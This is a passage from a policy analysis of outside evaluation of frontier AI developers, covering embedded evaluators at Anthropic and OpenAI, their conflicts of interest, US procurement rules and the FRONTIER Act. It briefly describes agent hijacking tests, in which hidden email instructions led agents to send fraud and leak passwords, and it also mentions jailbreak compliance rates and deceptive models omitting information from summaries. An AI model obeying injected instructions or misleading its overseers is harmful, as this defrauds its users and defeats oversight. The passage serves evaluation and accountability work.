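| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Veto over conclusions | No | No, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes |
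| How the work could end | Anthropic could withdraw access | OpenAI could withdraw access, or let it lapse after four months |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. This is a real concession, but it is hard to enforce because nearly any internal record of a training run contains something commercially valuable. OpenAI could usually find a legitimate reason to withhold an embarrassing record, and Apollo might suspect the real motive but be unable to prove it.

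Apollo Research had set a higher standard in September, when it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November it called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, but by 4 December it was less positive. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce likewise said its access fell short of employee level.

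OpenAI replied, according to Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. An evaluator with narrow access can still answer a narrow question well. If Apollo finds that one part of training rewarded a model for deceiving its developer, that finding is important whatever happened in the other parts. A favourable result is much less informative. If a fault were equally likely to arise in any of ten parts of training, an evaluator who saw only one part would miss 90% of faults even with perfect tests.

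### Who pays the evaluators

METR doesn't charge the companies it evaluates. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, which would include any fee for investigating the Hugging Face incident. It relies mainly on donations, but refuses them from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that in August METR announced it had raised $71 million in six months.

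That sum could pay for up to about 70 moderate-assurance audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimate cost $1 million or more each. Staff are scarcer than money, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* This shortage limits what more donations can achieve in the short run and gives METR a reason to choose its work carefully, since six people working at Anthropic can't work at OpenAI at the same time.

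Donations don't remove all of METR's financial ties to developers, which give it access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they sell usage. METR discloses this, and as a charity with $71 million, it could presumably buy some of that usage if it had to.

Apollo, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work where payment depends on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer can't take part in evaluating it.

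These rules address the crudest conflicts but not the incentive to win repeat business. Paid work does have advantages. An evaluator with many clients doesn't have to please a few donors, and fees can support more staff than donations would. Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI's terms suggests it hasn't been willing to stay quiet to protect the relationship.

Goodfire's possible conflict is much bigger. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal is some evidence that its leaders care about things other than money, but OpenAI could try again. If Goodfire's owners saw a 10% chance of a new $5 billion offer, and a harsh report would halve that chance, publishing it would cost them $250 million on average. No plausible evaluation fee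 comes close to that. A rule against evaluators owning shares in the developer wouldn't prevent this conflict, because it arises from the chance that the developer might buy the evaluator.

Even an evaluator that takes no money may go easier on developers to keep its access. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design and judgement calls of the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers. For instance, it offered companies a "silent exit" and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. The public version leaves out some interesting details that supported the report's main claims, with no note that they were removed.

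This admission is unusually candid, and it is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion. It also shows why Anthropic's October terms are an improvement, since contesting redactions is less awkward when the evaluator has a stated right to do so. That right is still worth less if the evaluator fears it won't be invited back after using it.

### Friends and former colleagues

METR's critics also point to its social ties. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff have come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some major funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that encourages using evidence to do the most good and has many supporters in AI safety. El Destape reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's connections to people and investors around Anthropic.

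An evaluator would be hard to staff without people who have worked for a frontier developer. Few researchers know how frontier models are trained, and most of those who do learned it at a developer. Someone who has never seen a training run may also miss the signs that something went wrong in one. But former employees may share a developer's blind spots, or give it the benefit of the doubt because they like the people there, and spending months in the same office could make this worse.

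METR's record at Anthropic is evidence against the simplest version of the criticism. METR published a critical review in October and reported in November that Anthropic was accelerating AI development while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. A captured evaluator would probably have published neither. But Anthropic wants people to take AI risk seriously, so some alarming findings may suit it. A finding that Anthropic's safety staff had hidden an incident, or that a rival had better safeguards, would be a harder test of METR's independence.

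The evaluator METR promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove, and OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded work. A cooling-off period can stop an evaluator from negotiating a job with the company it is examining, and disclosure at least lets readers judge friendships between evaluators and the company's staff.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

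Employees can tell an evaluator about problems that company documents may leave out, such as a test that nobody ran or an alert that everyone ignores. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. She complained that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to do so, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

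Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, lets it speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who hasn't been approved can't quietly report a problem to Apollo, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI first.

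As a rough illustration, suppose 20 employees know about a serious problem, and each independently has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If the evaluator can talk to only three of them, the chance falls to 27%, and it is lower still if the company picks those three for their discretion.

OpenAI also limits how evaluators can use what employees tell them. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or if Apollo can establish it some other way. There is a decent argument for this, since employees make mistakes and an evaluator that published rumours would soon lose its credibility. The agreement allows Apollo to look for a second source, as journalists usually do, but that source may be a record that OpenAI has decided not to share.

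If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is an important safeguard because readers can draw conclusions from a refusal if they know about it. Suppose 20% of the remarks Apollo wants to publish reveal a serious problem, and OpenAI confirms 30% of those and 90% of the rest. A refusal then raises the chance that a remark reveals a serious problem from 20% to 64%. OpenAI would have a reason to confirm more remarks to avoid this suspicion.

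The safeguard fails if OpenAI also refuses for ordinary reasons, so a company can hide bad news by being secretive about everything. If OpenAI also declined to confirm half of the harmless remarks, citing confidentiality, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of a serious problem to only 26%.

### Redactions and trade secrets

Redactions raise the same difficulty. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, which was separate from the embedded programme, drew on staff interviews and data about unreleased models, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could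 help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

The second reason deserves more weight than companies' usual complaints about trade secrets, because a report that explained exactly how AI speeds up research could speed up research elsewhere. But outsiders can't tell which reason explains each redaction, and both reasons allow a company to remove the most important evidence. The redactions here left METR's unflattering main conclusion intact, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was hiding bad news. Readers would have more cause for concern if a company published a favourable conclusion and redacted the evidence for it.

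A second evaluator could settle some of these disputes by reading the full report under the same confidentiality rules and telling the public whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion and whether the redactions were necessary. It would need to come from a different organisation, and the developer shouldn't choose it. This would cost far less than repeating the whole evaluation, though it would take up more of the time of the few people qualified to do one.

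### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR. OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records of the incident.

Two of the three link their dismissal to evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, whose account appears in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees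 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang saw the dismissals as a message to remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

OpenAI denies this. It told the Wall Street Journal that an internal investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information and violated company policy. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI later called the matter a significant breach of trust.

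Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain an incident to outside investigators has to decide every day what he may share, and he might eventually share something that a strict reading of the rules forbids. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Mowshowitz found that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he attributes this to the company's track record, which isn't evidence about these events.

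The effect on other employees depends on what they believe, regardless of who is right. In the example with 20 employees who know about a problem, suppose fear reduces the chance that each one mentions it from 10% to 2%. The evaluator's chance of hearing about the problem then falls from 88% to 33%, even if the evaluator can talk to all 20. If it can talk to only three, the chance is 6%. Written rules about what employees may tell evaluators would help, especially if the company promised not to punish anyone who followed them.

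Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened. OpenAI endorsed the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators, and signed its new agreement with METR about six weeks later.

### Six people and the comparison with banks

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. This precedent shows that outsiders can work within a company for years, see its most sensitive records and keep them confidential, contrary to some developers' claim that no outsider could safely have such access.

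Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process, while six people can't audit a frontier developer. He says the six would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would leave something unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive in the same article, saying that companies rarely grant such access voluntarily and that he hoped others would copy Anthropic.

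The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's concern about numbers. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigation still revealed the scale of the incident. A small team can find a great deal if it knows where to look, but it can't give much assurance about what it didn't examine.

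AI agents have improved since the summer and will probably take on more of the reading. If an embedded team relies on the developer's own models for this, a deceptive model could leave information out of its summary. A model from a different developer would be safer, but the developer may not allow a rival's system to read its internal records.

Adding inspectors is easier than changing who sends them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners, approve the members of the team or decide when they leave. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the team. Both companies also control the badges and logins that evaluators need for their work. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise not to veto METR's reports and still decline to have METR back.

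Withdrawing access would embarrass a developer, which gives the evaluators some protection. METR could announce that Anthropic had shut it out, and customers, investors and legislators would want to know why. The protection is weaker for engagements that last only weeks or months, such as OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce, because the developer can let them expire and describe them as complete.

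METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. Examiners report mainly to the regulator, and the public seldom sees what they find. But a regulator can order a bank to fix a problem, whereas METR can only describe the problem and hope that somebody acts.

### Comparing developers that allow different access

Comparing what evaluators found at Anthropic and OpenAI would mislead a company choosing between them, because the evaluators' access differs. Suppose one developer has 10 serious problems and evaluators with broad access find 60% of them, while another has 20 and evaluators with narrow access find 10%. The public reads about six problems at the first developer and two at the second, so the first looks three times worse even though it has half as many problems.

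If buyers took these counts at face value, developers would learn to keep access narrow. Buyers should therefore look first at what the evaluators were able to see. Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly helps them do this, and METR has also promised to describe the scope of its access at Anthropic. A buyer can treat a developer's refusal to give broad access as a mild warning sign, or a stronger one if most of the developer's rivals have agreed to give it.

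Buyers will also learn little about everyday reliability from these reports. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, which protects customers' privacy but prevents METR from reading customers' conversations to see how often the model gave wrong answers.

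## How governments check AI models before and after buying them

Anthropic and OpenAI decide what the evaluators in their offices may see. A government has more leverage than these evaluators because it can refuse to buy a model until the seller provides evidence. It can also run its own testing institute and share the results among its agencies. Suppose a test of how well a model applies benefit rules costs $500,000 and saves each agency that reads the results $20,000. No single agency would pay for the test, but it is worth running if more than 25 agencies use the results.

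A large enough buyer can also change what sellers offer everyone else. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving electricity. Manufacturers that wanted government orders had to comply, and they had little reason to make a less efficient range for other customers. *Market Development* (2024), by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, uses Energy Star as a model for how certification could help build a market for trustworthy AI. But no instrument can measure an AI model's safety the way a cheap meter measures a computer's electricity use.

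Governments have weaknesses as buyers too. They are under pressure to adopt AI quickly, few developers make frontier models, and moving thousands of staff from one model to another is expensive. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, used to wait for standards bodies to review a new technology, which took two to three years. According to Executive Gov's *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies*, the GSA now runs pilots first, then gives the results to the standards bodies. A two-year review makes little sense for models that developers replace every few months, but staff may already rely on a product by the time a standards body reviews it.

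### What the White House requires

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the main federal rules for buying AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers AI purchases in general. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, adds rules for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. A White House list from early July 2026 shows no replacement for either memorandum. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon told its buyers in October how to apply M-26-04.

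M-25-22 directs agencies to include terms in their solicitations and contracts for testing before award, checking performance and avoiding dependence on one vendor, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. This is sensible, but an agency can comply with a thorough test or a cursory one. A test before award could also miss that a vendor trained a model on flawed data or that the model's performance may degrade over time, both of which are concerns listed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

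Under M-26-04, an agency buying an LLM must ask the vendor for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card), user guides, and a way to report bad answers. The agency may also ask for the vendor's own test results for bias and accuracy, the instructions built into the model, and details of any training done abroad. It should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation.

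All of this is first-party evidence, and OMB doesn't require an outside evaluator to check it. The evidence also serves a narrow purpose, because the memo carries out an executive order against "woke AI" that requires models to be truthful and politically neutral. A model card may still include findings about security or dangerous abilities, and OMB lets agencies use the documents more broadly when they compare offers, if the solicitation includes suitable criteria. An agency could therefore already reward better safety evidence without a new rule.

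Many agencies buy models through resellers, which often know little about how the developer trained them. OMB realistically accepts that these vendors will have less information to give, but this means the evidence is weakest when there are several companies between the agency and the developer.

A third memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. An agency must test a "high-impact" system and assess its likely effects before using it, and must monitor it afterwards. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as whether somebody gets a job. The agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact, and its own chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

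In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advised that screening résumés with AI is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, thought agencies had been too cautious, according to Executive Gov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*. He may be right that human review makes many uses safer, but the exemption depends on officials actually doing it. Reviewing 400 records at five minutes each would take an official more than 33 hours, which is the time the AI summary is meant to save. An applicant rejected because the AI invented a gap in their employment would not know whether an official had checked the record.

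### What GSA's contract clause adds

A GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 covers products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It requires little new evidence about the model before award. Sellers must make their best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), they can show they have done so with the subcontractors' own statements and existing audit or certification documents. A SOC 2 report like those Delve's clients bought could presumably count.

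FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that, after award, the clause lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and suspend use of the model at any time. The seller must report any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers worse within seven days. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the seller must report security incidents within 72 hours and give the government a record of the steps an AI agent took.

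These terms address two problems with private purchases. The notice warns buyers that an earlier evaluation may have expired, and the right to test lets them gather evidence about the version they use. Software can also grade some answers far more cheaply than people can, which makes it easier to run the thousands of trials needed to rule out rare failures.

But automated grading works only when software can recognise a wrong answer. The clause also gives agencies the right to test but doesn't require them to do so. A model that handles 100,000 requests a day could process 700,000 with weaker safeguards in the seven days before the agency hears about the change. And a reseller can't report a change that the developer hasn't told it about.

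Companies and civil liberties groups got much of what they wanted from GSA's consultation, but some still object. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that she doesn't know exactly what that means. Sellers won't know either, and a test that vague is a poor guide to quality. Officials could also use it to punish a company for other reasons.

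### Security authorisation

The clause generally restricts government data to agreed premises or to cloud services authorised under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP is the clearest example of third-party evaluation in federal purchasing. Traditionally, a cloud company hires an accredited assessor to examine its security, and the government uses the assessor's report to decide whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can then reuse the work.

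Reusing assessments is a great advantage over the private market, where each customer has little reason to read a security report carefully. But the company still chooses and pays its assessor, as in Gujarat's old system. The assessment, like a SOC 2 report, is also weak evidence of whether a chatbot gives correct answers.

| Rule | Evidence | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Tests of the proposed product and checks on its performance | Vendor and agency | Before award and during the contract |
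| M-26-04 | Use policy, model card, user guides, reporting channel, and sometimes bias tests | Vendor, often using the developer's documents | Before award |
| M-25-21 | Tests, an impact assessment and monitoring for high-impact uses | Agency | Before and during use |
| GSA clause | Vetting of subcontractors, notices of changes and incidents, automated tests | Vendor, its subcontractors and the government | Mostly after award |
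| FedRAMP | Assessment of the cloud service's security | An outside assessor, usually paid by the cloud company | Before authorisation, then continuing checks |

None of these rules requires an outside evaluator to test whether the model gives correct answers or to examine how its developer manages catastrophic risk.

### What a one-dollar offer costs

In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic matched the price within days. Google charged 47 cents for Gemini. According to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI's ChatGPT*, Laura Stanton, who runs the purchasing service of the General Services Administration (GSA), said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. OneGov is GSA's programme for negotiating prices on behalf of the whole government.

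Trying a product first is usually good advice for a buyer that can't judge quality in advance, and a $1 licence put almost no money at risk. But during the year, staff learned to use the product and fitted their work around it, which can cost far more than the licence.

Suppose an agency has 5,000 employees, and switching to a rival model would take each of them ten hours at $60 an hour, or $3 million in total. An evaluator then finds that the rival would be worth $1 million more a year. Over the 27 months of OpenAI's next agreement with GSA, that comes to $2.25 million, which is less than the cost of switching, so the agency keeps its current model. If both models cost the same to learn from scratch, the evaluation would have been worth $2.25 million before the agency started using either one, but after the free year it doesn't change the agency's decision.

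The supplier can also use this dependence to raise its price. If the rival were equally good, the agency would save money by switching only if the supplier charged more than about $1.3 million a year extra ($3 million divided by 2.25). The right to suspend a model is also much less useful if the agency can't work without it. GSA's clause makes the seller pay some decommissioning costs when the government ends a contract for cause, but caps that payment at 25% of the order. On a $2 million order, the seller would pay at most $500,000, so the agency in this example would still pay at least $2.5 million of its costs.

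Charges based on use are now replacing the introductory offers. Since 1 October OpenAI has charged governments half its standard rate, with no minimum purchase, under an agreement that runs until the end of 2028. The agreement also covers state, local and tribal governments, so about 23 million workers are now eligible. Anthropic's new agreement gives agencies 40% off (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying AI models, used to be free but began charging in September (Will, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, 2026).

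GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects the higher costs to slow federal use of AI over the next eight to ten months. Executive Gov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports his view that agencies have relied heavily on trials and discounts. If he is right about the slowdown, agencies aren't completely locked in, since some will use AI less instead of paying more. But a better or safer rival gains nothing when agencies cut back without switching.

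FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that GSA credits its AI agreements with saving $1.4 billion across about 3.5 million employees, or about $400 each. The figure presumably compares the discounted prices with standard ones. If so, it overstates the benefit, because many agencies would never have bought so many licences at full price. It also leaves out the cost of switching later.

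OPM has a good defence against dependence on a single vendor. Its staff can use ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude, and Starr wants vendors to "compete for our business every day" (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). If employees in the earlier example already knew the rival and needed only two hours each to move, switching would cost $600,000 and pay for itself in about seven months. The agency could then still change tools in response to an evaluator's report. OPM's published measure of its tools is less helpful because it shows whether staff would recommend them, not how often they are wrong. In June the tools had a "net promoter score" of 17.9 on a scale from −100 to 100.

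Using several suppliers also protects an agency from political disputes, a risk that evaluating a model would not reveal. The Pentagon opposed the limits on surveillance and autonomous strikes that Anthropic wanted in its national security contracts. During the dispute, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* reports that GSA moved to take the company off its AI platform, then reversed course after a court injunction. In August a judge ruled that the administration must lift its wider ban, though a separate case continued.

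### Government institutes that test models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test AI models, including some before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and publish research on testing methods. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't rely on developers' fees, but they need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models or internal company records.

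Buyers could use reports like CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. It didn't need permission, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and anyone can run them.

One test measured hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and gave away passwords. In another test, when CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

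CAISI also found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. That matters to buyers because DeepSeek's main attraction was its low price. The hijacking result is even more useful, since an agent that leaks passwords harms its owner first and few agencies could run such a test themselves.

The comparison served American industry as well as buyers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes that industry, and the department's secretary used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. The measurements may still be right, and others could repeat them on the published weights. But CAISI had more reason to look for faults in DeepSeek than in the American models, so a harsh report on an important American supplier would be better evidence of its independence. The report was also less helpful to most agencies, which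 choose between American developers. Companies have since replaced every model in it.

It is unclear whether buyers act on such findings. Several US agencies had barred DeepSeek from government devices months before CAISI published its evaluation, mainly over data security, so it can't have caused those bans. M-26-04 directs buyers to collect documents from vendors but doesn't mention CAISI. A simple improvement would be for OMB to require agencies to read any relevant CAISI evaluation before they buy and record how it affected their choice.

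The UK institute publishes less information that helps buyers choose a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes progress across more than 30 models. In one comparison, experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve, which matters a great deal to the public, but it is of little use to a department choosing software to draft letters.

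More comparisons may be coming. In July 2026 CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, unveiled a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers never see the questions, their models are less likely to have learned the answers in training. Agencies would still need to know whether the selected areas resemble their own work.

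Federal agencies share prices more than they share test results. In March 2026, OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) told agencies to treat information about their purchases as an asset of the whole government, so an agency can learn that another paid less for the same software. Agencies should share test results in the same way. If ten agencies each check 3,000 answers from the same model on similar work and find no serious mistake, each can rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000, but by pooling their results they can rule out rates above one in 10,000.

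### The European Union's model clauses

The EU offers its public buyers voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses are based on terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. Buyers can choose a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk or a lighter one for other systems.

In the full version, the supplier promises to manage risks, document the system, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and allow human oversight. The supplier must also test the system before delivery against measures suited to its intended purpose. The buyer can have the system audited during the contract, and the supplier must cooperate.

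The EU clauses therefore start from a particular use, such as assessing benefit claims, while GSA's start from government data passing through a language model. The European approach is better for everyday reliability, because a test is most informative when it resembles the real work. The right to an audit also goes further than GSA's right to run automated tests, since an auditor can ask for records and question staff. But a town council may have neither the money nor the expertise to use that right, and a supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to say what data went into it, whatever the contract requires. GSA has more bargaining power than a town council and can make its clause compulsory in its own purchases.

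### Requiring an audit before purchase

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits of frontier developers a condition of purchase, with stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence. This would fill the largest gap in the US rules. An outside auditor would check developers' claims about their models and examine how they protect those models and use them internally.

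Governments have a stronger case for requiring audits than other buyers do. A hospital has little reason to pay for evidence about whether a model could be used to attack strangers. A government is responsible for those people too, so it can reasonably demand such evidence even if it doesn't improve the product for the government's own staff. One audit would also serve every agency, so no agency would have to pay for it alone.

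A rule that required only "an AAL-2 audit" would let a developer qualify even if it had done badly in the audit, because assurance levels don't measure safety. Agencies would also need to set minimum results and decide what happens when a company misses them. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes shows what can happen without minimum scores.

Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest developers. The paper's upper estimate for an AAL-1 audit is $600,000. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, so an audit at that price would cost about 60 cents per employee. A smaller developer with $2 million a year in federal sales would spend 30% of that revenue on the same audit.

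Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, has already complained about requirements of this sort. In a memo described in Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* (2026), he wrote that demands for certifications and business history "box out new entrants". He told agencies to expect a call asking how such a requirement affects a project's chances of success. The question is fair, and agencies often have no good answer when the requirement is a SOC 2 report. They have a better answer for an audit of a frontier developer if the auditor checks something important that the agency can't check itself.

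The government could reduce the burden on small firms by applying the rule only to frontier developers. A start-up that sells a scheduling tool built on Claude would rely on Anthropic's audit and provide tests of its own product. This wouldn't help a small company that trains its own frontier model, but such a model could cause as much harm as a large company's, so a public subsidy would be better than an exemption.

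Delay is a more serious problem. If an audit takes three months and a developer releases a new model every six, agencies that have to wait for each audit would spend half their time using a model the developer had already replaced, perhaps one with known security flaws. Auditing the company once a year and running a short set of tests on each new model would avoid most of the delay. Agencies could also use a new model for low-risk work, such as summarising public documents, while the auditor finished. Evaluators are scarce, so the first requirements should probably cover only the few largest suppliers.

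The government would also have to decide who picks the auditor. Many developers would look for a lenient one if they could choose. Officials could favour an auditor that would fail a company the administration disliked, or pass one whose product the Pentagon urgently wanted. Influence by officials is a practical concern because, in the dispute with Anthropic, the buyer wanted fewer restrictions than the developer did. Assigning auditors at random from an approved list, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would limit both kinds of influence, but the list would be short because there are so few qualified evaluators.

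## Laws that license or require evaluators

A law can require every large developer to hire an evaluator, whereas an agency that demands an audit before it buys can influence only the developers that want to sell to it. A law can also specify who may do the evaluation, who reads the report and whether a favourable report protects the developer in court. Most of the recent American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers.

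### Who would need an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Larger developers have greater duties.

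| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year |
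| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan. It needs technical expertise but no licence. A developer could get a good report by following a weak plan, although the government would set minimum requirements for plans. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the company's plan and practices reduce catastrophic risk enough, including risk from models it uses only internally.

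Under the bill, mitigation is sufficient if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Its expected loss is $100 billion, so it meets the standard. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would save $50 billion on average, but on a literal reading the bill wouldn't require the developer to add it. A better standard would also ask whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

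The bill also covers only a narrow set of harms. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime with little human oversight, or escaping control. The bill therefore doesn't cover an AI scribe that keeps recording the wrong drug.

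### How the bill tries to keep evaluators honest

Developers would choose and pay their evaluators in both upper tiers. For the annual audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves most conflict rules to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them. The rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The June draft instead gave the licensing power to the director of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

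An IVO must also demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence. The bill doesn't define this, and an IVO would presumably earn most of its fees from a few AI companies. Hardly any paid evaluator would qualify if the Under Secretary read the phrase strictly, but if fees were ignored, the requirement would not address the most familiar source of bias.

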